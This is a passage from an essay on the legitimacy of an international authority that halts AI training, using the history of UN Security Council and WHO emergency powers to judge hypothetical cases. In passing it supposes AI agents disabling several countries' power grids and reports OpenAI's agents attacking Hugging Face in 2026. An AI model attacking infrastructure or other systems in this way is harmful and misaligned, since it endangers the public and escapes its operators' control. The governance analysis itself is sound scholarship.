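After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the UN Security Council imposed permanent counter-terrorism obligations on every state, in effect legislating for the world. Brazil, India, Pakistan and others objected in 2004 that the UN Charter gave the Council no such role, but it legislated again that year to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists, and in 2014 and 2017 to deal with foreign fighters. Kreuder-Sonnen found that by 2014 hardly anyone outside universities objected.

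The World Health Organization (WHO) also kept powers it had taken in a crisis. During the 2003 SARS outbreak, it issued travel warnings for affected regions without prior authorisation from its members. Most governments considered its response a success, and in 2005 they adopted rules that let its head declare international health emergencies and recommend what members should do.

Other emergency powers shrank after they were challenged. The Security Council eventually accepted independent review of its blacklists of terrorism suspects. *Christian Kreuder-Sonnen. 2019. Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (Vabulas, 2020), a review of Kreuder-Sonnen's book, describes how the WHO's 2009 declaration of a swine flu pandemic triggered advance agreements to buy drugs, but the disease turned out to be relatively mild. Critics attacked the WHO's secrecy and its ties to companies, and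 the WHO accepted new limits on its emergency powers and rules on conflicts of interest.

The interests of powerful states cannot explain the difference at the Security Council, because the United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both the legislation and the blacklists. In *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, a summary of the book published by E-International Relations, Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the difference to which side could persuade others that the power was or was not proportionate. People are more likely to accept a power if the crisis still seems serious, the power clearly works, and it doesn't intrude much on individuals' rights. In 2004 many people still feared terrorism, and the Council's legislation mostly burdened states. The blacklists punished individuals without a hearing, and public fear had fallen by the time the dispute over them peaked,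 between 2006 and 2012.

If a halt authority followed this pattern, its powers over chips and training thresholds would tend to last, because their burden falls mainly on companies and governments. Its treatment of researchers would provoke more effective opposition. That is encouraging for minimal moral acceptability but less so for integrity. A founder's veto over inspections doesn't imprison anyone, so critics would have trouble turning it into a scandal, and it could survive for decades. A long period without incidents might help critics, because people would worry less about AI, but it might also help officials, who could cite it as proof that the halt was working.

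Vabulas points out that what looks like a power grab that became permanent may simply be a reform, made after a crisis showed that the old rules were inadequate. That seems a fair description of the WHO's 2005 rules, which member governments debated and adopted openly. The Security Council's legislation, by contrast, became normal mostly through repetition. A halt authority could fairly keep an emergency power through open debate and adoption, provided that democracies had a real say, but not through repetition. Vabulas also worries that organisations could accumulate large powers through a series of small steps that nobody examines, as a Director-General would by issuing one thirty-day order after another.

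Courts may not help much at the height of a crisis. In 2012 an Irish parliamentarian challenged the eurozone's new rescue fund, and the European Court of Justice upheld it under what Kreuder-Sonnen calls enormous public and political pressure. The same court had ruled against the European Union's sanctions on Yassin Kadi in 2008, seven years after the attacks that prompted them. The cases raised different legal questions, but the contrast suggests that reviewers should re-examine a halt once the initial alarm has faded.

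All this evidence comes from a few cases. Kreuder-Sonnen chose his cases to show that emergency powers appear and persist in very different organisations, so we cannot use them to estimate how often this happens. He calls persistence a tendency and does not specify when opponents can overcome it. This evidence is enough to justify putting an expiry date in a charter, but not to predict that a particular halt would become permanent.

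### A six-month halt after an incident

Suppose AI agents disable the electricity grids of several countries, and governments learn that developers are weeks away from completing two more powerful models. The governments set up a halt authority in ten days and stop all large training runs for six months. Data centres that inspectors can't yet verify must power down, so some hospitals lose software their doctors rely on. Companies can't appeal.

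Nobody could have built a much better authority in ten days, and the incident is strong evidence that the danger is real. If the authority funded an appeals panel in its second week, appointed the reviewers by its sixth and got the hospitals running again by its eighth, it would have a good claim to the exception. But the exception would not cover holding the developers' engineers for six months without a hearing, because any country with working courts could give them a hearing within days.

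A less serious incident might not excuse a failed criterion. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026, the company contained them and later paused some of its own training. Governments that wanted to do more could have begun with mandatory inspections, so it would have been hard to argue that a flawed worldwide halt was their only option.

The authority should expire after six months unless legislatures renew it, even if the danger looks much the same. Outside reviewers should report on its conduct before then, in the fifth month, when they would be under less pressure to defer to it than in the first. If legislatures did renew it, officials could no longer use haste to excuse any fault they had had time to fix.

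### The tenth year

A standing authority might reach its tenth year with the same faults it had at the start. Its founders would still veto inspections of their own sites, their laboratories would get most of the exemptions, and companies would have no independent appeal. Its officials would say every year that they intend to fix these problems, and that ending the halt would risk everyone's lives.

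Officials may be right about the danger, but by now an outsider has very little reason to believe that they will correct the faults. The critic who began 60 percent confident that they would do so would now be only 1.5 percent confident. Members have also had ten years to design a better authority, so officials would need to explain what had prevented them.

The authority's defenders might answer that the United States and China would leave if they lost their vetoes, so the choice is between a flawed halt and none. If that is true, nobody can correct the fault, and the authority does not qualify for the exception. Buchanan and Keohane say only that an institution "might" be legitimate when their conditions hold, so they don't rule out some other defence of a body that is indispensable but cannot be corrected. That defence would have to explain why people should treat the authority's orders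 as binding rather than merely tolerate it. It would also cover only the vetoes, because the authority could let companies appeal and treat similar laboratories alike without either country giving up much power.

### A danger too extreme to disclose

Suppose an authority announces it has discovered a training method so cheap and dangerous that any disclosure could lead to extinction. It refuses to publish the method, but it also refuses to say how many people it has detained, how many of its orders it has reversed, or whether anyone outside the authority has examined its evidence.

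The danger is a good reason to hide the method, perhaps for decades, but not to hide the number of detainees, which would not help anyone train a model. Outsiders would need this kind of harmless information to judge whether the authority was correcting its faults.

Outside reviewers with security clearance could examine the method and publicly confirm that it was dangerous. If the authority turned them away too, people would have only its word, and a corrupt authority would give the same warning. A more extreme danger would also excuse worse faults, so outsiders should demand stronger evidence as the claims become more alarming. They could tolerate a few days of silence while the reviewers travelled. If the refusal continued, Buchanan and Keohane would presume the authority illegitimate. Its officials could not rebut that presumption by pointing to a grim alternative, because nobody outside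 could tell whether it was grim.
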